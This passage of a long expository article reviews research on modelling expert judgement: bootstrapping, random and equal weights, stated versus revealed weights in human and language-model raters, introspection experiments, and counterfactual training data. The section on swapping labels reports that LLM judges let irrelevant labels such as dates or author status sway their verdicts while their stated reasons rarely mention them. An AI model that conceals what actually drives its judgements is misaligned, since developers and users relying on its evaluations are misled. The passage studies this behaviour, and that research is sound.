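Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. This *composite judge* had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical model, and fitting a model to the composite lowered the accuracy to 0.33. The accuracy fell because the model discarded more valid knowledge than random error. Averaging had already removed much of the error, raising consistency from 0.77 to 0.89. It had also kept valid patterns that several clinicians noticed but a weighted sum can't express, and C rose from 0.08 to 0.13.

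A general formula shows how many experts it takes. If *n* judges have an average accuracy of *r*, and their ratings correlate with one another at *ρ* on average, then

accuracy of their average = r × √( n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

Goldberg's figures imply that *ρ* was about 0.63. The average of two clinicians would then have reached 0.31, the same as the typical model, and the average of five 0.33. Averaging in a second expert therefore improves prediction about as much as replacing the first with a model. But averaging requires both experts to rate every new patient, whereas a model takes no more of anyone's time once it is built.

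If the experts can rate only one batch of cases, a researcher can fit a model to their average ratings. Modelling only the best expert would be better, since the most accurate of Goldberg's 29 models reached 0.43. But he found no reliable way to identify that expert without the diagnoses, as the more consistent clinicians were no more accurate than the others.

### The gain in other studies

In 1971, Robyn Dawes found the same effect in admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology graduate programme. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the students. A model of the committee, based on exam scores, college grades and the quality of the college, correlated at 0.25.

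This is weak evidence. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes could compare the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.2. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so the data exclude the applicants it rated worst and probably understate the committee's accuracy.

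*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined mathematical analysis with results from many studies. Camerer concluded that modelling a judge improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can safely do it even when they have no outcomes to check. Later evidence supports his conclusion that the gain is small more strongly than his conclusion that it occurs under almost any realistic conditions.

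Karelaia and Hogarth calculated G × Re for the tasks in their working paper and compared it with the judges' accuracy.

| Tasks | Judges | Models | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Judges received the cue values | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to find or interpret the cue values | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
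| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Some rows don't subtract exactly because of rounding and because not every paper reported every term. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can properly establish a model's accuracy. Most of the average gain comes from novices in laboratory tasks, and experts gained almost nothing.

Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks, and the models' average advantage was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They report a gain in 42 tasks, but their rounded figures show 35 gains, six ties and eleven losses. Four of the ties were weather forecasts. The forecasters' temperature predictions were already so accurate that a model had almost no random error to remove.

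The average gives more weight to tasks with more judges. Two studies, in which students predicted other students' grades or runners' marathon times, account for nearly half of the 0.07. Without them, the average would be about 0.05.

Replacing judges with models of their judgement improved predictive accuracy by 0.12 on average for novices and 0.03 for experts. In a subset of 44 tasks, correcting for measurement error raised the overall gain from 0.07 to 0.23. Kaufmann and Wittmann consider the corrected figure more accurate, but a hospital shouldn't expect to gain that much from a model.

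Experts also seem to gain more than novices in the corrected results (0.22 against 0.17), but this may be a mistake in the table. The uncorrected figures printed beside them for education are 0.15 for experts and 0.04 for novices, but the main analysis gives 0.04 for experts and 0.13 for novices. The expert and novice columns have probably been swapped.

### Random weights do nearly as well

In 1971, Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did, as a way of extracting the valid principles that a judge follows imperfectly. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong." He had wondered whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and had asked a research assistant to replace them with random ones. The assistant put all the cues on a common scale and kept only the direction of each cue, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They built 10,000 of these models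 for each set of data, and also tried equal weights.

The table shows the average correlation with the criterion in five datasets. The last column is for a regression fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
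| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Dawes first wrote that random weights did better on average than the judges' own weights. The table shows this in only three of the five cases, so his later statement that random weights do about as well is more accurate. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every case.

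Random weights work because moderately wrong weights produce predictions similar to those from the best weights. For two uncorrelated cues of equal spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although their weights are reversed. Positive correlations between cues make the predictions even more similar. Statisticians call this a *flat maximum*, because accuracy changes little near the best weights.

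Equal weights predict better than random ones for the same reason a composite judge predicts better than a typical clinician. Each random model is like a judge with odd priorities, and averaging thousands of them gives every cue the same weight. In the invented example, equal weights would reach an accuracy of 0.64, better than both the doctor and the model of the doctor.

Equal weights predicted outcomes better than the regression in three of the five datasets, because estimating good regression weights takes many cases. Dawes advised choosing regression over equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 cases per cue.

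Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with psychologists who assessed job candidates at a consulting firm. The psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. They had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

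Yu and Kuncel drew random positive weights for the seven qualities 10,000 times. In one version they applied the same random weights to every candidate, and in another they drew new weights for each candidate.

| | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for every candidate, on average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
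| New random weights for each candidate, on average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. Random weights that changed with each candidate usually lost. Yu and Kuncel report that these changing weights won 8% of the time in the 1980s sample, but this is hard to reconcile with the equal averages of 0.16, which would suggest that they won about half the time.

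Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistency matters more than the choice of weights. Their results probably overstate the gain from modelling a single psychologist. Each psychologist assessed only about 8 to 14 candidates on average, so some of the inconsistency came from psychologists disagreeing about which qualities mattered most. A single formula for all the candidates removes that disagreement as well as the inconsistency within each psychologist's own judgements.

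### Choosing the cues and their direction

Random weights work only if someone has already chosen relevant cues and worked out whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. If the researcher added four useless cues to the invented doctor's list, the accuracy of equal weights would fall from 0.64 to 0.45, below the doctor's own. If the researcher instead kept the original list but treated a normal ECG as more worrying than an abnormal one, accuracy would fall to 0.09.

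Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His best example is the study of Hodgkin's disease in which three pathologists' severity ratings didn't predict how long patients survived. The pathologists had also recorded specific features of each biopsy slide, and a regression on those features did predict survival. In Yu and Kuncel's data, the cues that the random weights combined were likewise the psychologists' own ratings of the seven qualities.

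Experts can supply the cues even when people disagree about the weights. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree how to weight stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The city adopted the bullet they found, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

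Whether the model or the expert predicts better can also depend on how the researcher scales the cues. In 1976, Robert Libby had 43 bank loan officers predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg pointed out that a few firms had extreme ratios, rescaled the ratios to reduce those firms' influence, and refitted the models, after which 72% of the models beat their officers. The rescaling was reasonable, but Goldberg chose it after seeing Libby's result, so a fresh set of firms would have been a fairer test. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time.

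Estimating the judge's own weights is useful when nobody has narrowed down the list of cues, even if almost any sensible weights beat the judge. A model of a doctor who ignored the four useless cues would keep its accuracy of 0.59, while the accuracy of equal weights would drop to 0.45. Equal weights are the better choice when experts have already agreed on a short list of cues that all matter.

### Mistakes that survive

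Removing random error leaves the judge's systematic mistakes in place. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what some piece of information means, a model of them will reproduce it. The model of the invented doctor gives pain too much weight for every patient, and fitting it to more ratings would only estimate that excessive weight more precisely.

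Modelling an expert helps little when the expert's weights are badly wrong. Models of the pathologists' severity ratings, for example, predicted survival no better than the ratings did. Learning how to combine the features on the slides required data on how long patients lived.

A model can also spread one person's mistakes. If one of a hospital's ten doctors would underrate certain patients, those patients might see a different doctor. If the hospital replaces all ten with a model of that one doctor, all of those patients get the low rating.

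### Facts the model doesn't have

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the model's advantage over the judge was only half as large when judges had to find or interpret the cue values themselves. They suggest that working out the cue values may be the key to good performance. A model can't examine a patient, so someone still has to take the history and read the ECG, and that person may notice things the formula leaves out.

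Meehl gave the classic example of such a fact. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists now use the term *broken-leg cue* for a rare fact that outweighs everything else.

Yu and Kuncel give two reasons why such facts seldom make experts the better predictors. The facts are rare by definition, so they can improve only a few predictions. People also see them where they don't exist, because an unusual detail makes a good story. The psychologists in the hiring data may have had information about candidates beyond the seven qualities, but they still did worse than equal weights.

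This answers the objection when all errors matter about equally, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 of the invented doctor's patients show signs of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and these signs make a case urgent whatever the other four facts are. A doctor who may overrule the model catches all 10 but also overrules it wrongly for 50 other patients. The overrides are worthwhile if missing a torn aorta does more than five times as much harm as an unnecessary override, which it surely does if the override only leads to an extra scan. A comparison of correlations could still favour the model without overrides.

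If experts can name such a fact in advance, the researcher can add it to the formula as a separate rule. A hospital can handle facts nobody foresaw by allowing overrides, recording the reason for each and checking later how often the overrides were right.

Another option is to combine the expert's overall rating with the other cues in a formula, so that anything the expert noticed beyond those cues still counts. Choosing a good weight for that rating requires data on outcomes.

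Without a record of outcomes, people may judge a formula by its most visible mistakes. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that tried the actuarial formula for diagnosing psychosis and dropped it because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had ever done better than the formula.

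## Stated and revealed weights in ratings of AI answers and in language models

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, so the raters are judges in the same sense as the invented doctor. Many developers now also use language models, the systems that write the answers, as raters. Researchers have compared stated and revealed weights for both human and model raters.

### What people reward in AI answers

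Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much it mattered to them that an AI's answers were factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. They then each held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

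Most participants rated nearly every attribute as important, with averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, meaning how far a participant's rating of each attribute was above or below that participant's own average.

To find out what raised the ratings, they took answers to the same message and compared them on twelve features that a computer can calculate from the text. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey, and the other five, which included length and formatting, had no counterpart in the survey.

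Length had the largest effect. With the other features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the message added 3.7 points, and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1. Phrases urging caution, used as a proxy for safety, made almost no difference. Nobody varied length while keeping content the same, so some of the 5.6 points may reflect the extra information in longer answers.

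### Three measures of the same attribute

If stated priorities match ratings, participants who say they care unusually strongly about factuality should reward factual answers more than others do. The test result depended on how each answer's factuality was measured.

| Measure | How it scores an answer's factuality | Extra reward from people who give the attribute higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 points |
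| Lens composite | All twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict whether readers find an answer factual | 0.33 points |
| Profile of the model | Other participants' average rating of how factual that model's answers were | 0.85 points |

The last column is an average over all seven attributes. It shows how much more a participant rewards an answer that is one standard deviation better on an attribute if the participant's priority for that attribute is one standard deviation higher.

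Most of the text proxies were only weakly related to what readers perceived. The density of numbers and capitalised words, for example, was almost unrelated to whether participants found an answer factual. A participant could therefore consistently reward factual answers and still appear not to, because the proxy measured something else. Researchers who used only text proxies might have mistaken this mismatch for poor self-insight among the participants.

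The profiles, which came from people's perceptions, reflected more than general quality. The average was 0.93 with the profiles analysed on their own, but fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. People who cared about creativity therefore favoured the models that others found creative, rather than just the better models.

Some of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging. A profile combines many people's ratings, whereas the lens composites predicted readers' perceptions poorly, and noise in a measure weakens its relationship with other measures. The match was also small in practical terms. In a typical conversation, a participant's highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart, so a difference of 0.85 points would rarely change which answer was rated highest.

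### Asking about length

The survey never asked about length, but in their written comments at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. A difference of one standard deviation in these requests changed the 5.6-point effect of length by about 0.8 points. The relationship also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations.

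People's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness. The size of the effect is uncertain because the keyword rules used to detect the requests missed about four in five.

Participants also rated their reasons for preferring an answer. These reasons closely matched their ratings of the answer on the same attributes, but were only weakly related to its measurable features. Someone who says "I chose this because it was informative" may be reporting a real impression without knowing that length helped to create it. But the reasons and impressions came from the same questionnaire, so a general liking for the answer could have raised both.

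### Predicting one person's choices

A model fitted to everyone's ratings predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher with 65.8% accuracy. Adding the most useful personal information, the participant's comments from other conversations, improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that used no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

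People differed in what they rewarded, especially in how much weight they gave to length. But each participant rated only about 21 answers, which is very few for estimating twelve weights. By comparison, the invented doctor gave 32 ratings for estimating four weights. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets correlated at only 0.02. The small gain from personal information therefore shows only what is possible with about six short conversations per participant, and a personal model could still be useful for an expert who had rated several hundred answers.

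### What written criteria leave out

Chen and colleagues used attributes from an existing survey, and better-chosen criteria might have predicted more. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a group's shared preference any set of written criteria could capture. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which jokes readers voted up. They turned these into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

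For each task they built three predictors. The first used only programs that check a text, for example by testing whether code runs. The second added written criteria, such as "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions", and had a language model score each text on them. The third, the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements, with the criteria scores as extra input.

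They measured each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so

share captured by the criteria = (AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria's improvement over a baseline of 0.5 was therefore 57% of the full model's (0.165/0.292).

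Across whole fields, the criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Results varied more between individual tasks, where the criteria missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs that checked mathematical correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site, while written criteria about clear, complete arguments predicted this better.

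Spangher and colleagues tried to find all the useful criteria. They proposed criteria with four automated methods, and estimated how much was left to find based on how often the last round produced new ones. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668.

The full model's advantage may not reflect only judgements of quality, because the model could also learn irrelevant patterns, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Removing the irrelevant features that the researchers found lowered its AUC for the stories towards 0.73. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.665, they would then capture 72% of the shared preference instead of 57%.

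The gap also doesn't show that people couldn't explain their preferences, because nobody asked the original judges for their criteria. Language models proposed and scored most of the criteria. When two people read texts that the full model rated much more highly than the criteria did, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, novelty or a twist at the end. Novelty is easy to name, but a language model may still be unable to recognise it from a one-line description. Spangher and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

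### Capturing the policy of a model judge

Developers who use a language model as a judge often ask it how important each criterion is. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) cites six papers that do this, and proposes asking the model to compare the criteria two at a time instead. In Cook and Stewart's 1975 study, weights from comparing cues in pairs predicted people's judgements no better than weights from dividing 100 points among the cues. With either method, a developer has to check the stated weights against the model's choices.

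Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated the revealed weights of 21 model judges. Each judge chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs, and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted a judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons.

The model judges' weights were very similar when fitted to separate halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. The reliability for the human participants in PRISM was 0.02, but the model judges had made tens of thousands of choices. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. For example, one of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and a newer one gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

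When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, so their disagreement seems to come largely from how they weight the attributes. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy, at 64%. A judge that already likes an answer might also call it clearer, which would make the fitted weights misleading. Cao and colleagues addressed this by using the same attribute judgements in every judge's regression. The weights still differed, and the predictions were equally accurate.

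However, a model's ratings can't simply replace people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

### Training a model on hidden weights

Nobody knows a human expert's true weights, so researchers have to compare one estimate with another. With a language model, they can choose the weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

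1. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and described the options for each by five attributes. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings.
2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and recovered the weights by logistic regression. These correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn.
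4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices.

The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the extra training, the models' reports were almost unrelated to the recovered weights, so common sense can't explain these correlations.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with characters whose preferences the models had to generate without training examples, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

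These correlations may reflect knowledge of each weight's sign more than its size. If true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gets every sign right but makes all the weights equally large will correlate with them at 0.87. A correlation of 0.75 therefore doesn't show that the models knew how much each attribute mattered. They may have known only whether it counted for or against an option.

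Researchers also disagree about where the reports come from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this experiment and similar ones as evidence that models can partly examine their own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the experiment's controls but say the models may be recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they make it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models how to describe Macbeth's preferences.

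### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B only on choices and tested it during training.

| Training steps | Correlation of the weights in its choices with the true weights | Correlation of its reported weights with the weights in its choices |
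|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well but described its choices badly. By 3,000 steps its descriptions were accurate too, though it was never trained to give them. Its choices improved only modestly over the same period, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the much larger improvement in its descriptions.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Atkinson and colleagues switched off the effects of training in successive groups of layers and found that the version that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough to be used by the parts that put things into words.

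An experiment with a smaller, 40-layer model supports this idea. The model's reports of its weights were inaccurate when the researchers trained all its layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced comparably accurate reports. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of two versions, because the researchers controlled which layers could store the preferences.

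Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much a model's choices and reports relied on the same components. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. They conclude that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored information as the choices.

However, they built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have contributed to the gap. Across 100 characters within the earlier version, the correlation between similarity and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.20. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model.

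The delay between accurate choices and accurate reports may not be general. Gemma 4 didn't show it, and when Qwen could reason in writing before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training. Some smaller Qwen models chose well but gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, which nobody has explained. All these models learned weighted sums of five attributes, so the results may not apply to a judge that combines many cues in more complicated ways.

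### Swapping one label

A simpler test needs no training and no access to the model's workings. The researcher shows a model judge two answers, attaches a label to each, and then repeats the comparison with the labels swapped. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. One label gave an answer's date as 2025 and the other as 1950. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of the 100 pairs when it had the newer date and in 42 when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Calling one author an expert and the other unknown shifted its choices by 18 points. The judge's brief written reasons never mentioned the labels.

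*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows some of the results.

| Labels | Texts | Judge | Shift towards the favoured label | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Explanations | Gemma-3-27B | 37 points | 46% |
| New or old | Stories | Gemma-3-27B | 31 points | 0% |
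| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Explanations | Qwen3-235B | 3 points | 46% |
| Male or female author | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 6 points | 0% |

How often a model mentioned a label did not show how much the label influenced its verdicts. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it had almost no effect on the verdicts, while Claude never mentioned the date of a story, which had a very large effect. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

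Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables give the net difference. A shift of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 verdicts in 100 changed, or more if some moved in the other direction. Small shifts could be due to chance, since each comes from only 100 pairs.

The net figure also helps interpret the reasons. If a label changes 30 verdicts in 100, an honest judge needs to mention it in only about 30 explanations. By that standard, Gemma's 46% for the dates of explanations may be full disclosure, but GPT-4o's zero is not.

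Some of the labels are somewhat relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to trust an expert. These reasons apply much less to stories, where several of the largest shifts occurred.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Kumar (2026) tested judges on 1,000 summaries with true, false and meaningless labels, and found that the judges' explanations tended to follow the labels. A prompting method called Proof-Before-Preference made both the verdicts and the explanations much less sensitive to the labels.

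### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Label swaps resemble the varied names in the German hiring study, but a researcher can't send one employer the same application twice under different names without arousing suspicion. A model judge doesn't remember an earlier comparison unless it's in the prompt, so a researcher can repeat the comparison with the labels swapped and see directly whether the label changed the verdict.

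The evidence about what judges admit is less comparable between models and people. Researchers who study human self-insight ask judges for the weight of every cue, including cues they might not think to mention. The model judges had to give a short reason for preferring one answer, and nobody asked them whether the labels had mattered. Leaving a label out of that reason isn't the same as stating that its weight was zero. For a proper comparison, a researcher would have to ask the model to rate each label's influence after a series of verdicts.

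Plunkett and colleagues do ask their models for weights, and compare the trained models' accuracy with the average correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, whereas the models' figure pools 500 attributes from 100 kinds of decision. A model that has learned Macbeth's preferences from 50 of his choices is also much like the observers in the human study, who judged another person's weights from that person's choices and reached about 0.63 for homes.

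Researchers learn less from repeating a case to a model than to a doctor. They usually set model judges to give their most probable answer, so an identical prompt should produce the same verdict even if a small change in wording could alter it. Changing the order of the answers or rephrasing the question tests consistency better. Two of the 21 judges in Cao and colleagues' study favoured answers in one position so strongly that the researchers left those judges out of some analyses.

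Researchers can also train a model to describe its weights more accurately, because they know the preferences they gave it. They don't know the true weights of a human expert, or of a model judge whose preferences came from its ordinary training, so they can only compare the reports with weights estimated from further choices. Plunkett and colleagues did this for the characters whose preferences the models had to imagine.

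## Collecting and using expert labels on altered cases

A machine-learning model can predict past records accurately for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict urgency from old files in which nearly every patient with an abnormal ECG was also old. The network can do well by relying mostly on age, but will then underrate the urgency of a 45-year-old with an abnormal ECG. Engineers call this a *Clever Hans* strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it. To correct the network, the hospital can change the age or the ECG in some files, ask doctors to rate the altered files, and train the network on their answers.

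### Choosing the features to alter

Altered cases are most useful for features whose effects can't be separated using the records alone. A developer can look for pairs of highly correlated features, ask an expert which of the two should matter, and count the records that break the pattern. In the invented hospital, those records are of young patients with an abnormal ECG and old patients with a normal one.

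Sometimes the developer doesn't know which feature the network is misusing. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use the network's own mistakes to find it. Their method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, has four steps, which the developer can repeat:

1. A generator changes an image just enough for the network to change its answer.
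2. A teacher compares the altered image with the original and decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the developer adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged data.

They tried it on images of rat follicles, the structures in the ovary that contain egg cells. Growing follicles have an extra layer of cells, but they tend to be bigger than primordial (dormant) ones, so a network can sort most of them by size. The generator might enlarge a primordial follicle until the network classifies it as growing. An expert would see that the extra layer is missing and keep the label "primordial". Training on that image would weaken the link between size and the label.

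Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method, which both had worked on, with several others. One was *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains the network's last layer on a balanced selection of existing images. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy averaged over four groups of images: each class with and without the misleading feature.

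| Task | Training images in the smallest group | Original network | Reweighting | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two rare groups | 8 | 51% | 52% | 95% |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 8 | 51% | 58% | 80% |
| Cancer in tissue slides, two rare groups | 8 | 55% | 63% | 79% |
| Cancer in tissue slides, one rare group | 8 | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| Follicles | 93 | 73% | 83% | 84% |

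Using altered images gave the highest accuracy in six of the nine settings Delzer and Bender tested. It helped most when almost no real images broke the pattern. With 93 images in the smallest group, reweighting did nearly as well without altered images, and Delzer and Bender think their set-up understated how well reweighting can work. A hospital whose records include a hundred young patients with abnormal ECGs should therefore try reweighting those records before it asks doctors to rate altered ones.

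The altered images don't always help. In the fourth row, they left average accuracy unchanged, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The gains may also be smaller for networks already trained on large image collections. Bender and colleagues' method raised accuracy on tissue slides by 23 percentage points for a network trained from scratch, but only by 3 to 5 points for versions built on a large pretrained model.

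These experiments provide little evidence about human experts, because the teacher was nearly always another network trained on data without the misleading correlation. A hospital that had such a network wouldn't need to correct its own. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, explained that these *oracle* teachers make experiments easy to repeat. Bender and colleagues did test a human teacher, who improved the network almost as much as an oracle did, but the task was judging the brightness of squares, which takes no expertise. When the teacher answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

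### Varying everything that matters

Researchers tried altered training data on text before images. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews to make negative ones positive and positive ones negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

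A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79% of new original reviews but only 56% of rewritten ones. When trained on both kinds, it classified 82% and 92% correctly, respectively. With only the originals, it had used a film's genre to predict whether a review was positive. Adding the rewrites removed that correlation, because each original and its rewrite had the same genre but opposite labels.

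In the same way, altered cases can teach a network to ignore features that do matter. If every file in a training set is paired with a copy that differs only in its ECG and has the opposite label, each kind of pain appears equally often with each label, so a network trained on these files will learn to ignore pain. Joshi and He (2021) proved in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that, for a simplified linear model, altering only a few of the relevant features can be worse than altering none.

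They found the same problem in real data, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model on edits that only inserted words and another on the same number of ordinary examples. The model trained on insertions did better on further insertions (79% against 75%) but much worse on edits that added or removed a negation (55% against 69%). Models trained on more kinds of edit did better on a different dataset.

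The remedy is to alter every feature the expert considers relevant and to keep the altered cases whose label stays the same. If changing the ECG moves one patient from "can wait" to "urgent", but another patient, who has pressing pain, is urgent with either ECG, the second pair of cases shows that pain matters too. Numerical ratings preserve this information automatically, because even if the ECG changes the rating by 20 points, the ratings of both versions still include the 30-point effect of pain.

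Several editors are better than one for the same reason. When two workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so one person's edits would have missed many of the words that made a review positive or negative.

### Screening for plausibility

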